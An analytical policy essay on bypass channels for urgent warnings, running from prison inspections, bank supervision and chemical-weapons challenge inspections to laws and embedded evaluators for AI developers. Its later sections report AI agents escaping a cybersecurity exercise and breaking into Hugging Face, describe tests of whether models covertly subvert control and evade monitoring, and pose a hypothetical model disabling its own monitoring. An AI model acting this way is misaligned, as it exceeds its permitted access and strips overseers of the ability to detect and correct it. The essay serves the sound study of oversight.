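A bypass channel may be hardly ever used because the regulator has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. Economists such as George Stigler and Sam Peltzman modelled capture as an exchange of benefits, but it does not require bribery. An inspector needs the operator's cooperation to learn anything, meets the same managers year after year and may one day want a job with them. Reporting a crisis over the managers' heads puts the inspector's working relationships and job prospects at risk, while the benefits go to strangers. If capture is the explanation, the channel's rare use reflects the operator's influence over inspectors, and the problems they decline to report will remain.

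Ayres and Braithwaite reject the crude version, in which regulation benefits only the regulated. But they take the problem seriously because of an awkward finding from the Australian study. Agencies were less likely to prosecute under four conditions:

- they regulated a small number of companies
- those companies belonged to a single industry
- the same inspectors were in regular contact with the same companies
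- many of the inspectors had come from the industry.

Capture would explain this pattern well, but so would honest cooperation. Tit for tat works only if both sides expect to meet again, and all four conditions make that likely. Repeated contact lets a regulator and a firm build trust, but it also lets a corrupt pair learn slowly and safely that they can make a deal. Limiting inspectors' discretion, rotating them and giving each agency several industries to watch would make capture harder, but would also weaken useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing public interest groups into the process as a third party. Publishing a warning has a little of the same effect, because it lets charities and journalists see what the overseer told the minister.

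An inspector general, who watches one agency from inside it, meets most of the four conditions that favour capture. So does the prison inspectorate. In 2025–26 the Ministry of Justice provided £5.4 million of the inspectorate's £6.1 million income, and some of the inspectorate's staff were on loan from the prison service. Yet Charlie Taylor, as chief inspector, used his last annual report to accuse the service of losing the fight against criminality in many prisons. These conditions are a reason to look for capture, but they do not establish that it has happened.

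### Prisons that got no letter

Deterrence and capture would both lead to few warnings, but sites would be safer under deterrence. A measure of how dangerous each site is would therefore help a great deal, because it is one of the figures missing from the calculation. For prisons, the closest thing to such a measure is the safety score.

Since the Urgent Notification process began, at least three prisons have received the lowest safety score without triggering a notification at the time. One was Pentonville, in 2019. Another was Foston Hall, a women's prison in Derbyshire, where inspectors found very high levels of violence and self-harm in late 2021. The news site Ekklesia reported that it was the first women's prison to receive the lowest safety score since the inspectorate developed its current framework more than a decade earlier.

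The third was Hewell in Worcestershire, which had a closed site and an open one. Inspectors visited in June 2019 and gave the closed site the lowest safety score for the third time running. Four of the eight scores across the two sites were at the lowest grade. In HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Hewell*, Peter Clarke, then Chief Inspector, explained that he had considered a notification but decided against it. He thought the process was best kept for cases "when there is no other obvious or feasible solution" and only the Justice Secretary could bring about the change. Hewell had enough staff, mostly reasonable buildings and a new governor, so he thought the prison could fix its own problems.

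Clarke was judging both how bad the prison was and how much the minister could add. This is a sensible way to ration a minister's attention, and it suggests another reason for rare use besides fear. But Hewell had already spent a long time in "special measures", the prison service's own scheme for failing prisons. Clarke thought the scheme highly unlikely to work there, and the prison's leaders were sceptical too. The ordinary route had failed three times, and bypass channels are meant for such situations.

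Taylor later gave less weight to a new governor when he sent his letter about Swaleside. Swaleside had worse scores than Hewell, which could explain the difference, but the two decisions still show how much depends on one person's judgement.

If the lowest safety score counts as an emergency, these three prisons show that not every emergency leads to a notification. Both Chief Inspectors could answer that safety is only one part of their criteria. Three examples also cannot show what proportion of prisons with that score go without a notification. The score is a poor independent measure, because the inspectorate that awards it also decides whether to issue a notification. An inspector who wanted to avoid a quarrel could raise the score and withhold the notification.

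Figures from other sources are harder to play down. At Leeds, 16 prisoners killed themselves between the 2023 inspection and the next one in July 2025, and no notification followed. In the inspectorate's surveys, 75% of men at Wakefield said they had felt unsafe, the same share as at Swaleside, but the inspectorate issued a notification only for Swaleside. Leeds and Wakefield may have been better run in other ways, and a single figure should not decide whether a prison gets a notification. Comparing deaths, assaults and survey answers across all inspected prisons, with and without notifications, would show much more about the threshold than counting notifications can.

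Comparing successive Chief Inspectors is another way to test whether the number of notifications depends on who holds the office. If one sends many more than the next while prisons stay much the same, the difference must come from the person. So far there is little sign of this. There were about three notifications a year under Clarke in 2018 and 2019, and 2.6 a year under Taylor from 2021 to 2025. The comparison is rough because the pandemic disrupted inspections and prisons also changed. Taylor's departure will allow another comparison. According to his final report, recent official figures show fewer assaults and inspection scores have improved, so a jump in notifications under his successor would be hard to attribute to worsening prisons.

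Clarke's explanation at Hewell points to the easiest test. If overseers recorded each case in which they considered a warning and decided against it, and published their reasons, outsiders could count the cases and read the reasons. A governor might present such a decision as evidence that the prison is doing well, but Clarke reduced that risk by publishing a harsh report alongside it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

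Disasters are a further test because they expose problems that an overseer knew about and did not escalate. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed had its own powers to order the bank to fix problems, so no bypass channel was involved. But its examiners still had to decide whether to escalate a known problem, as inspectors with a bypass channel do.

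The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure (Federal Reserve, 2023) put most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, who had mishandled basic risks, but it also criticised the Fed. In his covering letter, Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". They had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they did too little to make sure the bank fixed them. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

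GAO, Congress's auditor, traced the delay. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that federal supervisors had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same month, as early as 2018. They took no enforcement action, the step that would have required the banks to fix the problems. In earlier testimony, GAO set out what happened near the end:

1. The Fed's San Francisco branch rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until 2022.
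2. It downgraded the bank in June 2022.
3. It began work on an enforcement action in August 2022.
4. The bank failed seven months later, before the action was ready.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises some banks, did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed. GAO reported that the FDIC initially estimated the two failures would cost its insurance fund $22.5 billion.

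This case counts against several of the six explanations. Emergencies may be rare among banks, but this was one, and nobody escalated it in time. Informal pressure was plentiful but did not work. The threat of enforcement did not work either, since the bank left 31 warnings unresolved. The bank behaved as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect of a firm that can stall without facing tougher consequences.

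A vague trigger is a much better explanation. GAO found that the Fed's procedures for moving from a low-level concern to an enforcement action were often unclear or unspecific, which may have delayed action. It asked the Fed to add measurable criteria. According to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024), the FDIC had a similar weakness and told GAO that it planned to make its examiners "require, instead of consider, escalation" in certain situations. This would move the trigger from discretionary towards mandatory.

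American banking law already had a mandatory trigger. Under prompt corrective action, supervisors must step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but capital tends to fall late, after bad management has done the damage. In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other signs of trouble. In 2024, it asked Congress to consider requiring them, so that supervisors would have to act on unsafe practices before losses appeared. In its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general similarly recommended guidance that would make supervisors of large banks weigh future risks as well as financial indicators.

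Capture is harder to judge. In its second report, GAO (2024) recommended that the FDIC rotate the case managers who oversee large banks, a standard remedy for capture. The FDIC disagreed, and GAO maintained the recommendation. This shows that GAO saw long relationships as a risk at the FDIC, but it isn't evidence that closeness to the bank held back the Fed's examiners in San Francisco.

Silicon Valley Bank can also be a misleading example, because it was chosen for having failed. Similar banks had about ten open warnings each on average, and most of those banks survived. A rule that forced supervisors to escalate every open warning would have made the important ones hard to spot. A rule based on how many warnings a bank had and how long it had left them open might have singled out Silicon Valley Bank, but someone would have to test it on the banks that did not fail.

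### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains a channel that nobody appears ever to have used. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member state may ask the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty, to launch a "challenge" inspection. The request comes from another member state rather than a professional inspector, but the accused state cannot filter it. In 2021, the Arms Control Association was still urging members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections".

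The convention took effect in 1997, so its challenge inspections have gone unused for almost three decades. This cannot mean that every member has kept the rules. In 2020 an OPCW team found, without a challenge inspection, reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

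One explanation is that states have other routes. The OPCW can also investigate alleged use of chemical weapons, and its head can start an investigation when the allegations are serious. The International Peace Institute (2017) noted that OPCW teams can deploy in under 24 hours. A state that wants the facts after an attack therefore has little need for a challenge inspection, which is more confrontational. This explanation is weaker for a suspected secret stockpile, where there has been no attack to investigate and a challenge inspection would be most useful.

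Some lawyers wanted to use challenge inspections even after an attack. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) argued for one, citing Douma, where a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter in April 2018 killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. He called the procedure "uncharted territory".

That phrase suggests why states may hold back. The first request would itself be a diplomatic event, because the government making it would be accusing another state in front of the whole membership. It might also have to reveal some of its intelligence. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the evidence had been moved, the accused state could claim to be innocent. And since any member can make the request, each can wait for another to do it.

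The threat of an inspection at a rival's request may have deterred some governments from starting or continuing a secret programme, and such decisions would leave no public trace. Syria shows only that the threat failed to stop one government. But Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a threat must occasionally be carried out to stay credible, and this one never has been. The procedure has probably become harder to use with each year of disuse, because a state that invokes it now must also explain why this case is worse than all the earlier ones.

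The tests that help with prisons are of little use here. There is no agreed count of the opportunities to use the channel, so its rate of use can't be calculated. Nor is there a single office-holder whose replacement would change the pattern. A government that drafted a request and then dropped it also has good reason not to disclose that.

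## Who can legally take an urgent concern over an AI developer's head today?

Most laws on advanced AI are too new to have a record of use, so they have to be judged mainly by their wording. They differ in whether anyone other than the developer can send an urgent concern to a public official, whether they must send it, and whether the official must answer. Voluntary arrangements, such as companies' agreements with outside evaluators and the White House accord of September 2026, create no legal duty to send a concern or to answer one.

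Most of these laws rely first on incident reports, which come from the developer itself.

### The EU's qualified alert

The clearest bypass channel already in law is in the European Union's AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives the grounds and the contents. An implementing regulation adds the voting rule and the means of delivery, which Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces. Together they create this procedure:

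1. The panel has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members vote to send an alert.
3. The panel writes down the facts, its reasons, a point of contact at the developer and anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered on its own initiative.
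4. It sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides. The panel can later correct, modify or withdraw it.
5. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers to assess the matter.

To take the first step, the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, even if nobody has been harmed. An American auditor under section 10A, by contrast, must first give the company a chance to act. The panel can also withdraw an alert, which makes it easier to send one based on provisional findings, as prison inspectors have to do when they write within a week.

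The vote is a bigger obstacle. An alert needs a majority of all the members, so on a panel of 60, an expert who noticed something alarming would have to persuade 30 colleagues. The regulation's recitals justify the vote by the consequences an alert could have for a developer. That is a reasonable concern, but the vote makes the channel slow unless the panel prepares for emergencies. The panel may add more specific procedures to its own rules, and a fast vote by email would be an obvious one.

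Neither article sets a deadline for the panel to vote after a member raises a concern, or for the Commission to respond.

In response to an alert, the Commission can use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to demand documents from a developer, test the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights. The Commission can also use these powers without an alert, so an alert mainly adds information and some pressure.

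It is unclear how much pressure an alert puts on the Commission, which "may" act on it but does not have to. The AI Office must inform the AI Board of any measure it takes under these articles. If it takes none, neither Article 90 nor Article 18 requires it to tell the Board or give the panel a reason. The interface has a function for closing alerts, but Article 18 does not say what must happen before someone closes one.

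The panel also has limited access to evidence. Unlike a prison inspector, it has no right to enter the organisation it is concerned about. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission may decline. Otherwise, it relies on published research, its own tests and what people tell it. The panel may be good at spotting dangerous capabilities in publicly available models, but it is much less likely to learn of dangers in models that a company is still training or using only internally.

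The panel was appointed in June 2026, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August, so there has been little time for an alert. Outsiders might not hear of one anyway, since neither article requires anyone to publish it. The Urgent Notification, by contrast, gets much of its force from its public letter.

### California's employees and auditors

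California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Under SB 53, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the same office, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The law also bars developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees can go to the state Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health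 or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Of the two, the protection for employees is more useful in an emergency because it covers a danger that has not yet caused an incident. But it only gives employees a right to raise concerns, like the right of Boeing's unit members to speak to the aviation regulator, and the Attorney General has no duty to reply within a set time.

Neither provision fully covers outside evaluators. They are not the developer's employees, so the protection does not apply to them. They can report an incident as members of the public, but a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon is not an incident until something happens. A confidentiality agreement may also stop them from passing on what they saw.

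A newer California law deals with outside assessors directly. Under SB 813, which the Governor approved on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations, meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It has until January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which creates no route for an urgent warning. A designated organisation must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on:

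- its standards and methods
- changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence
- changes to the information in its application.

An organisation that found a grave danger at an AI company could comply with this duty without mentioning the danger. The Act requires the agency to consider certain grounds, such as conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping, when it writes rules for suspending or removing an organisation. Failing to warn the state is not one of the listed grounds, though the agency might treat it as conduct that calls the organisation's integrity into question.

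SB 813 also does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a July hearing, noted that California had considered several requirements for independent AI audits and enacted none.

Earlier drafts went further. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and required those bodies to decertify any that fell short. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, so decertification would have removed that protection and served as a kind of warning. A later draft dropped certification but still required an annual report on whether existing measures were adequate to reduce the risks, and the final Act dropped the report as well.

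For a time, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors, was also enacted. The final text does not include that condition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. Officials will hear sooner, but the report still comes from the developer. Illinois has its own statute, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups with California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws on frontier safety. The summary is a guide to a federal bill that would override parts of all three states' laws. It is unclear whether either New York or Illinois requires an auditor to warn the state of an urgent danger.

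### A duty to warn, in a bill

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closest to a mandatory channel for AI. It would cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would put the heaviest duties on "very large" developers. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI, counting their affiliates.

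Each very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have to give this verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the developer uses only internally. An EU panel member has no comparable access. The verifier would send three kinds of message to the government.

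| Message | When the verifier must send it | Who receives it first | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | At least every six months | The Under Secretary and the developer, simultaneously | The developer, to the verifier within 14 days and to the Under Secretary within 30 |
| Supplemental report | Within seven days of deciding that an earlier assessment, remedy or company statement no longer holds | The Under Secretary and the developer, simultaneously | The developer, to the verifier within seven days and to the Under Secretary within 21 |
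| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion | The Commerce Secretary | Nobody |

The referral answers the first two questions well. The verifier, who is outside the developer, must send an urgent concern to a member of the Cabinet, and the developer can't edit or withhold it. The bill also doesn't require the verifier to tell the developer about a referral, so the verifier could avoid alerting managers suspected of hiding evidence.

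The other two messages go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer gets no advance notice, unlike an agency head who receives a seven-day letter.

### When the duty would apply

The duty to refer depends on the verifier judging both that the model "fails to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and that this failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

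The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of event, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Taken literally, this definition includes risks that are present today even if the harm is years away, so a cautious verifier could refer many cases.

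However, mitigation counts as acceptable if it ensures that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who believed that a model would bring enormous benefits to medicine could therefore accept a considerable chance of disaster and send no referral. People disagree widely about the benefits and dangers of advanced AI, so two honest verifiers could look at the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. The duty to refer is formally mandatory, but whether it applies depends on the verifier's opinion, as it does for inspectors general.

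The 72 hours also start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier reluctant to upset its client could delay the start by continuing to test.

One provision would make that harder by requiring a supplemental report to assess whether the issue that prompted it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who withdraws an earlier clean assessment must therefore state in writing whether it thinks such a risk is imminent, and the Under Secretary can challenge that statement. The public would probably not see it, because the bill requires developers to publish redacted versions of the regular assessments but not of the supplemental reports.

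### The verifier's incentives

The developer would choose its verifier from the licensed firms, much as a company chooses its auditor. The bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary and does not itself limit a developer's freedom to change verifier. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The experience of bank auditors suggests a real risk that they would not be.

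The main penalty for a verifier that stayed silent would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary's regulations must provide for revoking a verifier's licence if it fails to meet its obligations or if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could avoid revocation on the second ground by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer ignored it. Verifiers would therefore have a strong commercial reason to report problems in writing.

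But removing a licence is drastic, and it would be hard to do if only two or three firms could do the work. Britain's financial regulator had the same difficulty when its main sanction for an auditor that stayed silent was disqualification. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day but sets no comparable fine for a verifier that fails to make a referral. It also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That protection may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but a careless verifier would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits.

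A verifier can also refer a developer's violations, such as a refusal of access, to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have signed up. The bill makes these referrals optional, which is an odd choice for refusals of access because they are so easy to prove.

Smaller companies would get weaker scrutiny. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor would report to the developer, which would send a redacted copy of the report to the government. The bill doesn't require the auditor to report an urgent danger. As in California, a member of the public could report an incident confidentially, and the Under Secretary could choose whether to review it.

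### What the Commerce Secretary may do

A referral is a request for the Commerce Secretary to consider an emergency order, which could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts, and could skip the usual notice to the developer if the danger was too imminent to allow for it.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have only five days left to replace the provisional order with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

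These powers are much stronger than those a minister has after most bypass warnings. But under the bill the Secretary "may" use them, not must, and has no duty to answer the verifier. A Secretary who thought a referral was mistaken, or who did not want to halt a leading American company, could leave it unanswered.

Congress might not find out about a referral that led to no order. It would receive a copy of each order within three days and a twice-yearly report on the use of these powers, but the bill does not require either to mention such referrals. State attorneys general are a partial safeguard, because those who opt in can receive the referrals too. They could ask questions in public, subject to any limits on sensitive information, but could not issue an emergency order themselves.

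Another clause would make an ignored referral matter more. It makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans, but if the Commerce Secretary does nothing, nobody else in the federal government can restrict a model on that ground.

The verifier might not be free to go to the press either, because developers could impose confidentiality requirements as long as these were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. Anthropic, a leading developer, has proposed a looser rule. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information but otherwise leave them generally free to publish concerns, including about the developer's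 conduct.

There is a case for leaving the Secretary some discretion over whether to make an order, because verifiers will sometimes be wrong and stopping a widely used model could itself do serious damage. But those risks are a poor argument against requiring a written reply, in which the Secretary could still reject the warning and explain why.

Fathom, a non-profit organisation that has promoted the verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safety measures early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the bill, the government would hear about lesser problems through the verifier's reports, but it could restrict a model only once there was an emergency.

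### The bill's prospects

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further step by early September. Jay Obernolte, the Republican leading the bill, said later that month that he hoped for a hearing in November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he suggested the House might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. There is no sign that it has become law.

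If a bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that the new majority is eager to investigate technology companies but its plans for AI are still unclear. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship may help it return.

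The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, says its targets include the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause does not mention protecting employees who speak up, so that part of SB 53 might survive, though a court may have to decide.

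### Britain's institute without powers

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, often before their release, by agreement with the companies. It has no statutory powers over developers, so it cannot demand a model, inspect a company's records or order anyone to delay a release.

The institute's staff can still warn the developer directly about an urgent finding and ask it to fix the problem. Because they work for the government, they can also tell the Technology Secretary the same day, and the developer has no formal chance to intervene. In that sense the institute has an easier route to a minister than the EU's panel has to the Commission. But no statute specifies which findings must go to the minister, how soon, or what the minister must do next.

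The prison inspectorate's letters have some effect even though it has no enforcement powers, but warnings from the AI institute would probably have less. The institute sees only what a company agrees to show it, and may worry about being shown less next time. The Technology Secretary also doesn't run AI companies the way the Justice Secretary runs prisons, and could do little with an alarming report except try to persuade the developer, warn other governments or ask Parliament for new powers.

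### The answers side by side

| Law or body | Can anyone but the developer send an urgent concern to an official? | Must they? | Must the official answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, qualified alert | Yes, the scientific panel, by majority vote | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes. Certain employees can go to the Attorney General, and the public can report incidents | No | No |
| California, SB 813 | It creates no route for urgent concerns | No | No |
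| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Unclear for auditors | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill, not in force) | Yes, the verifier of a very large developer | Yes, within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, as part of the government | No statutory duty | No statutory duty |

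## Can outside evaluators inside AI companies raise an alarm beyond them?

A right to warn an official is of limited use to overseers who cannot enter the company, such as the EU's scientific panel. In autumn 2026, the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work on their premises as embedded evaluators.

Outside evaluators' agreements with AI companies mostly determine what they may do with an urgent finding. At OpenAI, they can reach a committee of the board and publish after the company removes confidential material. It is much less clear whether they may report an emergency to a government.

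### Pledges and an accord

The promises followed an investigation that showed how much a short visit can miss. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI risk. Reuters reports that they planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator who stays for months can ask for missing files soon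 after noticing a gap.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He pledged to have independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models from inside the company, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

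On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document, though Trump called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, so each company could decide what its evaluators would see and whom they could tell.

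### Anthropic and Faculty

Within a week of the pledge, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

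Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's". They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, which an outsider with access only to the model could not do.

Anthropic adds that embedded evaluators "can also report incidents", but that phrase gives no recipient or deadline. The company acknowledged that many details were unsettled, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. On the day of the announcement, it was therefore still unclear how Faculty would report an emergency.

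Like a company's auditor, Accenture would also have financial reasons not to raise an alarm. Anthropic will fund its work directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. And because Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, it has an interest in their continuing to trust the technology.

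More evaluators may reduce that problem. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name others within weeks. Anthropic was in talks with METR, which would fund its own work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

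The right to publish came under pressure soon after the pledges. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. It told Reuters that those it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other.

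A right of approval is hard to reconcile with publishing "without editorial control". If the right applies to Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Anthropic could stop Faculty from publishing a warning.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements are narrower and more detailed. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI posted on 16 November, introduced four evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the post in his newsletter, thezvi, and press reports describe other terms of the agreements.

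| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | Finding and fixing faults during training by studying how models work internally | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |
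| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

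Reinforcement learning, the subject of METR's work, trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

Apollo's agreement is the best documented. It will test four claims:

- training did not give the models a reason to subvert OpenAI's control
- demanding tests do not provoke them into trying
- they have not tried during use inside the company
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

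The third claim matters most for raising an alarm, because it concerns what models have already done on OpenAI's computers. Apollo may examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the claims, models and periods that both sides have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

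METR has more freedom, since it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but it works in a smaller area. The first assessment covers a single training run, which OpenAI concedes in a footnote is less than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. A second assessment would examine the systems OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models, once METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

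Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults in models during training, which could well make those models safer. Its findings go mainly to the people building the models, so it is the least likely of the four to warn anyone else.

Transluce's six-week stay at OpenAI is the shortest with a published length. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results influence decisions to release a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the first stage as an exercise to produce independent insights for both the company and the public.

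OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). METR and Transluce work without payment, though they could accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models.

### An emergency in the fifth week

A hypothetical case shows how these terms would work in a difficult situation. Five weeks into the pilot, Apollo's researchers find signs that an unreleased model has been switching off parts of its own monitoring. An engineer hints to them in a corridor that managers have known for a month.

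Because the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company therefore learns that the engineer wants to talk before the researchers hear the details. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they hear informally. That may be adequate for routine questions, but an engineer afraid of losing their job would probably stay quiet.

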